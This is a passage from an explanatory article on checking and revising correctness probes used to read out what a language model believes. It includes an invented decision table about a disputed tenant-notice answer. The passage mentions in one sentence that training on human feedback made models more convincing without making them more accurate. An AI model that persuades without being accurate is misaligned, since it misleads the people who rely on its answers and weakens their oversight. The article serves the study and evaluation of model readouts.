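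Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and they admit that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic. But their main warning still applies. Where nobody has the true labels, a method can fail without anyone noticing. When the aim is to read out correctness, the most salient feature might well be endorsement instead.

### When the model's concept is better

Sometimes the model is right when people disagree with it, usually because it has learned more than they have, as in the task where annotators scored 60%. The intended concept hasn't changed, so the developer only needs to relabel the data.

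Less often, the model's boundary is the better one, and the definition should change. For example, the answer key for Lu's film questions allowed only one actor per part. A readout that accepted every actor listed for a part would disagree with the key, but it would be closer to what people mean by "correct".

Before accepting a revision, the developer should be able to state the new boundary in plain words, and people who know what the concept is for should prefer that boundary on cases selected without the readout. A persuasive argument from the model is not enough. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

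If the revision rests on a factual claim, that claim should also be checked independently of the model. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. A concept like "this explanation is easy to follow" has no comparable independent check. The model can help reveal that people apply the concept inconsistently, but people have to decide what it means through considered judgement.

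The developer should finalize the new definition before calculating any scores with it, test it on fresh cases, and keep reporting the old score as well. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to remove a mismatch by redefining the concept to fit the model.

### A decision path for one disputed answer

In this invented example, a model says that a tenant must give 30 days' notice. A correctness probe scores the answer 0.92, but its label is "wrong" because a new law raised the period to 60 days last year. The developer has collected a few hundred similar answers about rules that have changed.

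| Step | What the developer finds | What would have led elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relabel | Three housing lawyers with the current law all mark the answer wrong | If they had marked it right, **relabel** it and recheck similar answers. If nobody could tell, **stop using the probe as a target** for such questions |
| 2. Ask for reasons | All three cite the new law | If one had accepted 30 days for older leases, and the others found this reasonable, **restate the concept** to specify the type of lease |
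| 3. Refit | On 100 outdated answers that the model endorses and 100 current ones that it rejects, the old probe has an AUROC of 0.12. New linear and non-linear probes reach at most 0.54, which is no better than chance | If a new probe had reached 0.95, **repair the readout** by replacing the old probe |
| 4. Intervene | Pushing down the old probe's direction makes the model withdraw 71 of 100 outdated answers. A random push of the same size makes it withdraw 5 | If neither push had much effect, try other layers and methods before blaming the model |

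The model seems to act on something like "this matches what most documents state", and the developer can't find a usable signal for "this is the current law". The developer should therefore stop using the probe as a target for rules that may have changed, and can instead base the reward for those questions on checking the current legal text. The developer can keep using the probe for arithmetic if it has passed its conflict cases there.
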